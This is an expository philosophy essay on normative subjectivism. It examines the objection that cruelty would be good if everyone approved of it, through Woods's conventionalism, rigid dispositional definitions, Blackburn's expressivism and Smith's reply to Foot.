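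Sobel's account implies that activism would be good for the young man and philosophy would not. Dale Dorsey argues that idealization can play different roles in a subjectivist theory. In his version, something is good for people only if they actually value it, and they count as valuing it only if their attitude would survive accurate information. Neither career counts as good for the young man on this version. On the strict view, philosophy is good for him now, because he wants it now.

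Defenders of the strict view think we would have trouble explaining without it why it is wrong to disregard his enthusiasm. They seem to ask too much of a theory of well-being. We can respect a friend's decision to spend her savings on a doomed restaurant because it is her decision, without thinking the restaurant is good for her.

They have a better argument about the value of finding things out. Part of the pleasure of learning about wine is being surprised by a bottle, or growing tired of one we used to love. If we judged every glass by the tastes of our fully informed selves, we would miss what was good about the early ones. Some of the early charm of love affairs and friendships also comes from how little the people know about each other.

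The strict view can handle some mistakes without idealizing anyone. The man with the glass of petrol has no basic desire for petrol. He wants gin, or something that will quench his thirst, and petrol is neither. If Sobel has always wanted to eat things he enjoys, pineapple is a means to something he already wants. Defenders of the strict view can also criticize a desire because it rests on bad information or conflicts with the person's other desires, while holding that its object is to some extent good for the person. The young man will probably stop wanting to be a philosopher once he becomes one, and the career will then no longer be good for him. His friends might therefore have reason to let him spend a month in a philosophy department before he commits.

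None of this determines whose desires to use for an imagined life. The lift attendant's love of her job would be an actual desire if the State had conditioned her, but the schoolteacher's horror of that job is her actual desire now. The strict view rules out improving either desire, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

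## Would cruelty be good if everyone wanted it?

The schoolteacher and the lift attendant disagree about one person's life. A better-known objection to subjectivism imagines that everybody's attitudes had been different. Suppose that people everywhere approved of kicking dogs for fun. The objection runs:

1. According to subjectivism, whether cruelty is good or bad depends on people's attitudes.
2. So if everyone had approved of cruelty, cruelty would have been good.
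3. But cruelty would not have been good, however many people approved of it.
4. So subjectivism is false.

Everyone in the World State got what they wanted, but these dogs would not want to be kicked. A subjectivist who counts animals' desires can therefore condemn the kicking even by the desires held in that situation, if the dogs mind it more than the kickers enjoy it. Subjectivists who hold that approval and disapproval make things good or bad will find the objection harder to answer, since dogs presumably have no opinion about whether kicking them is right.

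Some subjectivists might accept that cruelty would have been good, but most would rather deny that the second premise follows from the first. We can put the attitudes in a grid like Bykvist's, with societies in place of lives.

| | About kicking dogs in our world | About kicking dogs in the cruel world |
|---|---|---|
| **Held in our world** | Disapproval | Disapproval |
| **Held in the cruel world** | Approval | Approval |

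If we judge the cruel world by the attitudes people would have there, the second premise is true, but it means only that kicking dogs would be good by those people's standards. Accepting the third premise then means denying something that everyone can accept. If we judge the cruel world by the attitudes we have now, the third premise is true, because we disapprove of kicking dogs there as well as here, but the second premise is false. This is the same ambiguity as between Hare's two propositions, applied to a whole society, and the objection works only if we switch from one set of attitudes to the other between the second premise and the third.

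The third premise is obvious, but that does not show that objectivists are right, because we would find it just as obvious if we were judging the cruel world by our own attitudes. The premise may still be about cruelty itself and nobody's attitudes, as an objectivist will say.

### Our norms and theirs

*Footing the Cost (of Normative Subjectivism)* (Woods 2018) gives a more exact account of the two ways of judging. Its working example of a subjectivist theory is *conventionalism*. On this theory, people have a reason to do something just when, and because, a system of conventional norms that governs them directs them to do it.

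Conventionalists don't have to mention conventions when they give their reasons. Woods compares their theory with legal positivism, which says that something is law because lawmakers decided on it and people recognize those lawmakers. Someone who says that an act is legal doesn't have to cite these facts as a justification. Similarly, a conventionalist can say that we shouldn't kick dogs because it hurts them, and appeal to the convention only to explain why the pain counts as a reason.

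Woods represents a point of view as a pair, ⟨*c*, *n*⟩. The *circumstance* *c* is a set of non-normative facts, including how people behave and what dogs feel, and *n* is a system of norms. Applying the norms to the facts gives a verdict about what someone has reason to do. We write ⟨*c*, *n*⟩ ⊨ *A* to mean that *A* is true from that point of view.

A circumstance *c* also gives rise to norms, *n*(*c*), which the people in it accept. Let *c*′ be the cruel world and *n* our own system of norms. We can judge the cruel world by applying our norms to its facts, ⟨*c*′, *n*⟩, or by applying its own norms to them, ⟨*c*′, *n*(*c*′)⟩.

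A claim about reasons is *evaluatively* universal if it is true from ⟨*c*′, *n*⟩ for every circumstance *c*′. It is *ontically* universal if it is true from ⟨*c*′, *n*(*c*′)⟩ for every *c*′. For example, someone whose only norm is to produce as much happiness as possible will apply it to every society, even those that have never heard of it. By that person's norms, the claim that we have reason to produce the most happiness is evaluatively universal. It is not ontically universal, because the local norms in many of those societies require something else.

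Conventionalists have to give up ontic universality, since different circumstances give rise to different norms, but they can keep evaluative universality. By a strict version of our own morality, nobody ever has a reason to be cruel merely for fun, even in the cruel world.

But conventionalism does not guarantee that our norms apply everywhere, since that depends on what the norms are. Woods thinks it rude to expose his feet to other people, but this gives him no reason to keep his shoes on in a Turkish household, because his norms of etiquette require him to follow local custom. Our norms about cruelty have no similar clause. If they did, they would permit kicking dogs wherever people approved of it.

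### The conditional about kicking dogs

"If *A*, then *B*" now has two meanings, depending on whose norms we apply in the imagined circumstance. Woods uses the usual account of counterfactuals, on which the "closest" circumstance is the one most like ours.

- Evaluative: in the closest *c*′ such that ⟨*c*′, *n*⟩ ⊨ *A*, it is also the case that ⟨*c*′, *n*⟩ ⊨ *B*.
- Ontic: in the closest *c*′ such that ⟨*c*′, *n*(*c*′)⟩ ⊨ *A*, it is also the case that ⟨*c*′, *n*(*c*′)⟩ ⊨ *B*.

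The accepted manuscript of Woods's chapter has *n* instead of *n*(*c*′) at the end of the ontic formula. This must be a slip, because with *n* we would still be judging *B* by our own norms.

Let *A* be "our conventions permit kicking dogs" and *B* be "kicking dogs is all right". *A* is about which norms people accept, so it is true in the cruel world whichever norms we apply. To assess the evaluative conditional, we apply our own norms to *B*. Dogs in the cruel world still feel pain, and our norms forbid causing pain for fun, so *B* is false there, which makes the conditional false. A conventionalist can therefore give the verdict the objector wanted.

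We assess the ontic conditional by applying the cruel world's norms to *B*. Those norms permit kicking dogs, so *B* is true there, which makes the conditional true.

Woods thinks people who find the ontic conditional absurd are probably confusing it with the evaluative one. He also tries to show that the ontic conditional is less alarming than it sounds. We disapprove of kicking dogs because it hurts them, we sympathize with animals, and dogs are our close companions. If people approved of kicking dogs without having any false beliefs about them, at least one of these facts would have to be different. Perhaps, in the closest such world, dogs would enjoy being kicked, and kicking them might then be all right by our norms too.

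Suppose instead that the people there have no sympathy for animals but are otherwise like us. Woods thinks their attitudes would fit together so badly that this world would be too remote to affect the conditional. He also doubts that we could imagine these people at all if we changed the rest of their psychology to match. He borrows a comparison from Barry Stroud, who discusses Wittgenstein's example of people who measure amounts of wood by area instead of volume. We find this irrational because we picture them measuring and counting everything else as we do. To imagine them properly, we would have to change all of that too, and then we might have no clear idea what to think of them.

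Woods says many ontic conditionals of this kind are false even if subjectivism is true, but the one about kicking dogs is not. Kicking dogs is permissible by any conventions that permit it, whether or not the dogs enjoy it. If they enjoy it, the conditional is true but harmless.

He also exaggerates how strange the approving society would have to be. In Elizabethan London, crowds paid to watch dogs attack a bear chained to a post. They could see the bear was suffering, and many were no doubt fond of their own animals. We can understand such people even if we find them repellent. Woods recommends explaining repulsive behaviour by false beliefs wherever possible, or by religious and cultural convictions that overwhelm sympathy. Some spectators may have thought God had made animals for human use, but others probably just enjoyed the fight.

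Subjectivists should accept the ontic conditional and explain why it does not matter. It means only that bear-baiting was all right by the standards of people who approved of it, and objectivists can agree with that. It does not imply that we should watch bear-baiting or think well of the people who did.

### Referring to our attitudes as they actually are

Other subjectivists have tried to get the same verdict about cruelty from the meaning of "good". Dispositional theories of value explain what is good by what people are disposed to respond to in some favourable way. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, distinguishes two kinds of definition that such a theory might use, and gives the example of being funny:

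- Flexible: something is funny if and only if it is disposed to amuse us when we pay suitable attention.
- Rigid: something is funny if and only if it is disposed to amuse us *as we actually are* when we pay suitable attention, as such attention actually is.

Both definitions pick out the same jokes in our world, but they differ for situations in which people have a different sense of humour. A flexible definition picks out whatever amuses the people in that situation, whereas a rigid one still picks out what amuses us here.

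López de Sa offers a test for deciding which kind of definition fits a word. He asks whether *The Simpsons* would still be funny if the show stayed exactly as it is but our sense of humour changed so much that nobody would laugh at it. The philosopher Gerald Lang thought that we would not take seriously the suggestion that it would, and López de Sa concludes that being funny is flexible. He finds the same with "tasty", "comfortable" and "fashionable".

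Most people would say, by contrast, that kicking dogs would still be bad even if our sensibilities changed so that it no longer troubled anyone. By this test, "good" and "bad" have rigid definitions, at least when we use them in moral judgements. Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone suggested something along these lines in 1980, and David Wiggins did so later. They can say that cruelty would be bad even in a world where it troubled no one, because we, as we actually are, disapprove of it.

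López de Sa argues for a flexible account of values in general. He admits that his case rests largely on intuitions about how to describe imagined situations, that people often say they don't share these intuitions, and that his arguments might therefore seem to beg the question. Defenders of the rigid definition have the same problem. They choose it because they already think that cruelty would be bad in the cruel world, so they can't use the definition to show this.

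### Lewis's doubt about rigid definitions

David Lewis presented the best-known dispositional theory in *Dispositional theories of value*, published in 1989 and reprinted in Lewis (1999). On his theory, a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions, where valuing it means desiring to desire it. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that these conditions are ones in which people are acquainted with the thing through imagination. How many people "we" includes depends on how widely the disposition is shared. In the limiting case, someone who calls a thing valuable speaks only for themselves.

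On this theory, people can be wrong about value. A woman might not wish to care about music simply because she has never really imagined what caring about it would be like. If she would wish to care about it once she had imagined it, she is wrong to say that it has no value for her. Nolan quotes Lewis's description of his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

Lewis asked whether his definition holds in every possible situation, and so whether other things would have been values if we had been disposed to value them. He answered that his theory does not quite imply this, but that "it comes too close for comfort". A rigid definition blocks the implication, but he doubted that it removes the worry and thought it mainly makes the worry harder to express.

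We can see why if we imagine how people in the cruel world would talk. They might define "good" rigidly, as we do. But when they say "as we actually are", they refer to the attitudes people have in their world, just as someone who says "here" in Paris refers to Paris. So they can say truly, in their own language, "Cruelty is good, and it would have been good even if we had all hated it." We can say truly that cruelty is bad and would have been bad even if we had all loved it. These claims don't contradict each other, because each group uses "good" to refer to its own attitudes.

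A rigid definition therefore lets us say that cruelty would be bad even in a world where everyone wanted it, but if we had been cruel, the same kind of definition would have let us say that cruelty was good. Woods's approach has an advantage because it keeps our attitudes out of the meaning of the word, so he can let our norms of etiquette give way to local custom while our norms against cruelty do not. If we defined every evaluative word rigidly, keeping our shoes on would be rude in any household, real or imaginary, as long as we actually disapproved of it.

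The rigid definition also has a problem when attitudes change over time. Suppose that over the next two centuries people come to enjoy seeing animals hurt. They will live in the actual world too, so a definition that refers to people as they actually are leaves it unclear whether to count their attitudes or ours. We could exclude theirs by referring to people as they actually are *now*, but our descendants could add the same word, and it would then refer to their time instead of ours.

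The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar account of what is right in a 2008 blog post, *The Meaning of Right*. He expects people to say that wanting to kill someone, and thinking it right, would not make it right. He explains this by arguing that what we call right is an enormous abstract computation that does not depend on the state of anyone's brain. A pill that made us want to kill people would change what we did, but not the answer to that computation. But people in the cruel world might use the same word for a different computation, and changing their desires would not change the answer to that one either.

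### Expressing disapproval instead of reporting it

The philosopher Simon Blackburn reaches the same verdict about cruelty without defining "good" or "wrong" in terms of anyone's attitudes. As an *expressivist*, he thinks that people who say kicking dogs is wrong are expressing disapproval, much as they might by saying "Boo!", rather than reporting that they disapprove.

In *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, Suikkanen explains how this helps with imagined situations. Consider the sentence "Kicking dogs is wrong only if I disapprove of it." Someone who says this conveys that they do not now disapprove of kicking dogs in a situation where their moral attitudes have changed. Most of us do now disapprove of kicking dogs in that situation, so we should reject the sentence. We express our disapproval by saying that the wrongness of kicking dogs does not depend on our attitudes.

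Blackburn treats the second premise of the objection as a moral statement, and a bad one. Anyone who accepts that cruelty would be good if everyone approved of it expresses a favourable attitude now to cruelty in that situation. An expressivist who hates cruelty in every situation has no reason to accept the premise, because she relies on an attitude *about* the situation, not one that anybody would have *in* it.

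Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in 1998 that expressivism collapses into the subjectivism it was meant to avoid. They claimed that we have agreed to say "Kicking dogs is wrong" only when we disapprove of kicking dogs. To keep to this agreement, speakers must believe that they disapprove. They inferred that the sentence is true when this belief is true. If so, moral statements would report attitudes as well as express them.

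Michael Ridge pointed out that the argument needs a further premise, that whatever we have to believe to say something sincerely is what makes it true. That premise is false. To say sincerely that grass is green, I may have to believe that I believe it, but my statement is true because grass is green. James Dreier compared moral statements with the command "Open the door!" People can properly give the command only if they are in a position to give orders and willing to do so. But they are not reporting these facts when they give it, and we cannot infer from the words "Open the door!" that the speaker has commanded something.

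Suikkanen finds these replies plausible and offers another argument, which does not rely on the premise that Ridge rejected. It concerns the conditions under which people can use a sentence correctly.

1. Kicking dogs is wrong if and only if I can now use the sentence "Kicking dogs is wrong" correctly to make a statement.
2. I can now use the sentence correctly if and only if I can now say it sincerely.
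3. I can now say it sincerely if and only if I now disapprove of kicking dogs.
4. So kicking dogs is wrong if and only if I now disapprove of it.

The first step is meant to be trivial, like saying that grass is green exactly when people can correctly say that it is. The third depends on a view about sincerity. If people are sincere whenever they *believe* that they disapprove, the conclusion will be about that belief rather than their disapproval.

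The second step is the controversial one. A racist might sincerely say that it is wrong to give ethnic minorities equal rights. Expressivists will want to say that he is using the sentence incorrectly because his statement is false. Suikkanen asks what they mean by "false". If they mean that the statement does not match the moral facts, they have stopped being expressivists. If they are only expressing their own support for equal rights, it is hard to see how this support could make the racist's statement incorrect.

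Expressivists might reply that people use *any* sentence correctly, in the relevant sense, when they say it sincerely. The same argument would then show that grass is green if and only if I now believe that it is. I could not consistently deny this, because I would have to think either that grass is green and I don't believe it, or that I believe it is green and it isn't. Yet nobody concludes that the colour of grass depends on my beliefs. Suikkanen still thinks the moral case is worse, because I know what it would be for my belief about grass to be false, but expressivists have not told me what it would be for an act not to be wrong when I disapprove of it.

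Even if Suikkanen's argument succeeds, it does not bring back the objection about cruelty. Its conclusion concerns what I disapprove of *now*, and "if and only if" means only that both sides are true or both are false. As he accepts, this doesn't imply that kicking dogs would stop being wrong if I stopped disapproving of it. He thinks the conclusion is awkward for another reason. If what is wrong always coincides with what I disapprove of, my own attitude to an act will be the best evidence about whether it is wrong. But conscientious people who wonder whether a training method is cruel to dogs will watch the dogs rather than consult their own attitudes.

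Blackburn could allow for error by counting moral statements as true when they fit the attitudes a person would have after making those attitudes as coherent and well informed as possible. We can then say our present attitudes might be wrong. But Suikkanen points out that someone's most coherent and informed set of attitudes might, in principle, condemn kindness and tolerate torture. Expressivists would then have the same difficulty as Carlsmith, who wanted to be free to reject an idealized self that turned out to be a monster.

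### The people in the cruel world can do the same

So far we have used only the top row of the grid, but people in the cruel world can use the bottom row. If they judge every situation by the attitudes they have now, they will approve of kicking dogs in our world as well as in theirs, and may think us feeble for leaving dogs alone. They can dismiss our attitudes as a product of our upbringing, and say that kicking dogs would be good even if everyone became as squeamish as we are.

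Michael Smith, who defended the advice model of idealization, raised this difficulty in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the symposium with Lewis and Johnston where Lewis first presented his theory. He was responding to the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who denied in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972) that morality gives everyone reasons to act regardless of what they care about. She noticed that people tend to panic at this denial because they fear that they or others might stop caring about what they care about now.

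Foot thought the panic was unnecessary, and reminded her readers of the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War. The people of Leningrad did not panic at the thought that only their loyalty and devotion stood between them and the German army, and that no law of reason required them to love their city. Foot suggested that moral people might likewise be volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and truth and against oppression.

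Smith thinks the comparison fails when we ask people to justify themselves. A citizen of Leningrad could list the things she loved about the city. If someone asked why she loved these and not the attractions of Berlin, she could be content to answer that she had grown up in Leningrad. Someone who fights for justice would not be content to say that he had grown up among people who cared about it. He thinks justice *merits* his devotion, and tries to give reasons that would also move people who don't yet care.

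It would be absurd for the citizen of Leningrad to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin, since the Berliner has made no mistake. She may dislike him, but Smith distinguishes disliking people from disapproving of them. He dislikes constant grinning, but he does not think there is anything wrong with people who do it, and he would readily get rid of this dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive. Suppose I care about justice as well as myself, and you care only about yourself. If neither of us can justify our attitude to the other, then according to Smith I can no longer seriously disapprove of you, and can only dislike you in something like the way he dislikes grinning.

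Subjectivists can point out a difference between the two attitudes. I don't mind the thought of no longer objecting to grinning, but I do object now to a future in which I no longer care about justice. This is a present desire about a situation in which my values have changed, and it explains why I would refuse a pill that made me indifferent to justice but might accept one that cured my distaste for grinning. Smith, who once made a similar suggestion, now replies that it may mark a difference but "does nothing to remove the arbitrariness of that dislike". He says that in some other possible world he dislikes the person he is in this one for not caring only about himself, and that each of these attitudes looks peculiar beside the other.

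The objection also applies to rigid definitions and to Blackburn's reading. People in the cruel world can define "good" rigidly by their own attitudes, or express approval of cruelty in every situation, including ours. We cannot show that our attitudes are the right ones by pointing out that they are the actual ones, because people in the cruel world will say the same of theirs.

### Judging others by our own norms

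Woods answers that moral practice can manage without reasons that everyone would have to accept. His first example is chocolate, which he finds unremarkable. Most people think this strange, tell him he is missing something and urge him to try it again, though they know that tastes differ. Similarly, people who drive on the right may feel that everyone in Britain drives on the wrong side, even if they know that the choice of side is arbitrary. We keep judging and acting by standards that we recognize as contingent.

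Moral judgement has more important uses than talk about chocolate does. We use it to put pressure on one another and to coordinate what we do, and we can do both by applying our norms to other people whether or not they share them. If you reject a reason I offer you, I don't have to withdraw my criticism. Woods says my own normative beliefs already give me evidence that you are mistaken.

Arguing with people requires more than judging them, because argument usually needs some common ground. A. J. Ayer described moral argument as a search for a deeper commitment that the other person shares. If a man sees nothing wrong with punching someone, we might ask whether he thinks it is fine to hurt people, and then whether he thinks it is fine to cause pain unnecessarily. Sometimes the search fails, as when Kate Manne imagines a man who is nasty to his wife and finally says he really does not care.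 She thinks something has then changed between us and him. There may be no point in reasoning with him anymore, though Woods insists we can still judge what he does.

Woods thinks that such people are rare. Most people share much of their outlook, and he understands Foot's remark about Leningrad in this way. It did not occur to the people there that their neighbours might stop caring, because that would have been almost inhuman. He argues that, for practical purposes, our reasons need to hold only in situations where people are more or less like us, and subjectivists can accept that they do. The Elizabethan crowds make this less reassuring than he supposes, but they also support his point about argument. People who enjoyed bear-baiting still minded when their own children, and perhaps their own dogs, were in pain, and a critic could appeal to that.

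This is a good reply to the claim that we could no longer condemn cruelty if we believed subjectivism. But Smith complains that we could not think of cruel people as making a *mistake*, and the chocolate example does not answer that. Those who urge Woods to eat chocolate would not accuse him of an error if they thought about it, and he agrees that it is irrational to suppose that everyone's own tastes give them reason to like chocolate. Also, if my normative beliefs are evidence against yours, yours are equally evidence against mine.

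Both sides use the same method, but that alone is not the problem. Two astronomers can point the same kind of telescope at the same planet and report different numbers of moons. Objectivists about value would see their disagreement with people in the cruel world in the same way. Each side would claim to be right, and perhaps neither could convince the other, but at least one would be wrong. Subjectivists can say only that the cruel people are wrong by our standards. They have to admit that we are wrong by theirs, and that nothing apart from attitudes makes our standards the correct ones.

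Judging the cruel world by our own attitudes therefore rebuts the argument that subjectivists must call cruelty good wherever people want it, but not the charge that our attitudes are arbitrary. How much that matters depends partly on what we expected from morality. Foot's volunteers would go on fighting oppression even if they believed that only what they cared about made their cause correct, and the people they rescued would be no less free. But a volunteer who wanted to be able to tell the oppressors that they had overlooked something would be disappointed.

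Smith wants more than the volunteers have, and he says this would require principles of reason that lead from facts about our circumstances to conclusions about what is desirable. His example is that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is desirable, other things being equal. If such a principle is valid, people in the cruel world who know that dogs feel pain and see no reason to stop kicking them are irrational, much as they would be if they wanted something and did not care about the means to it. However, Smith gives only the form of an answer to Foot, because he does not prove that any such principles exist. If there are none, he thinks judgements about what is right are strictly speaking false, unless we conclude that rightness is not everything we took it to be and revise the concept.
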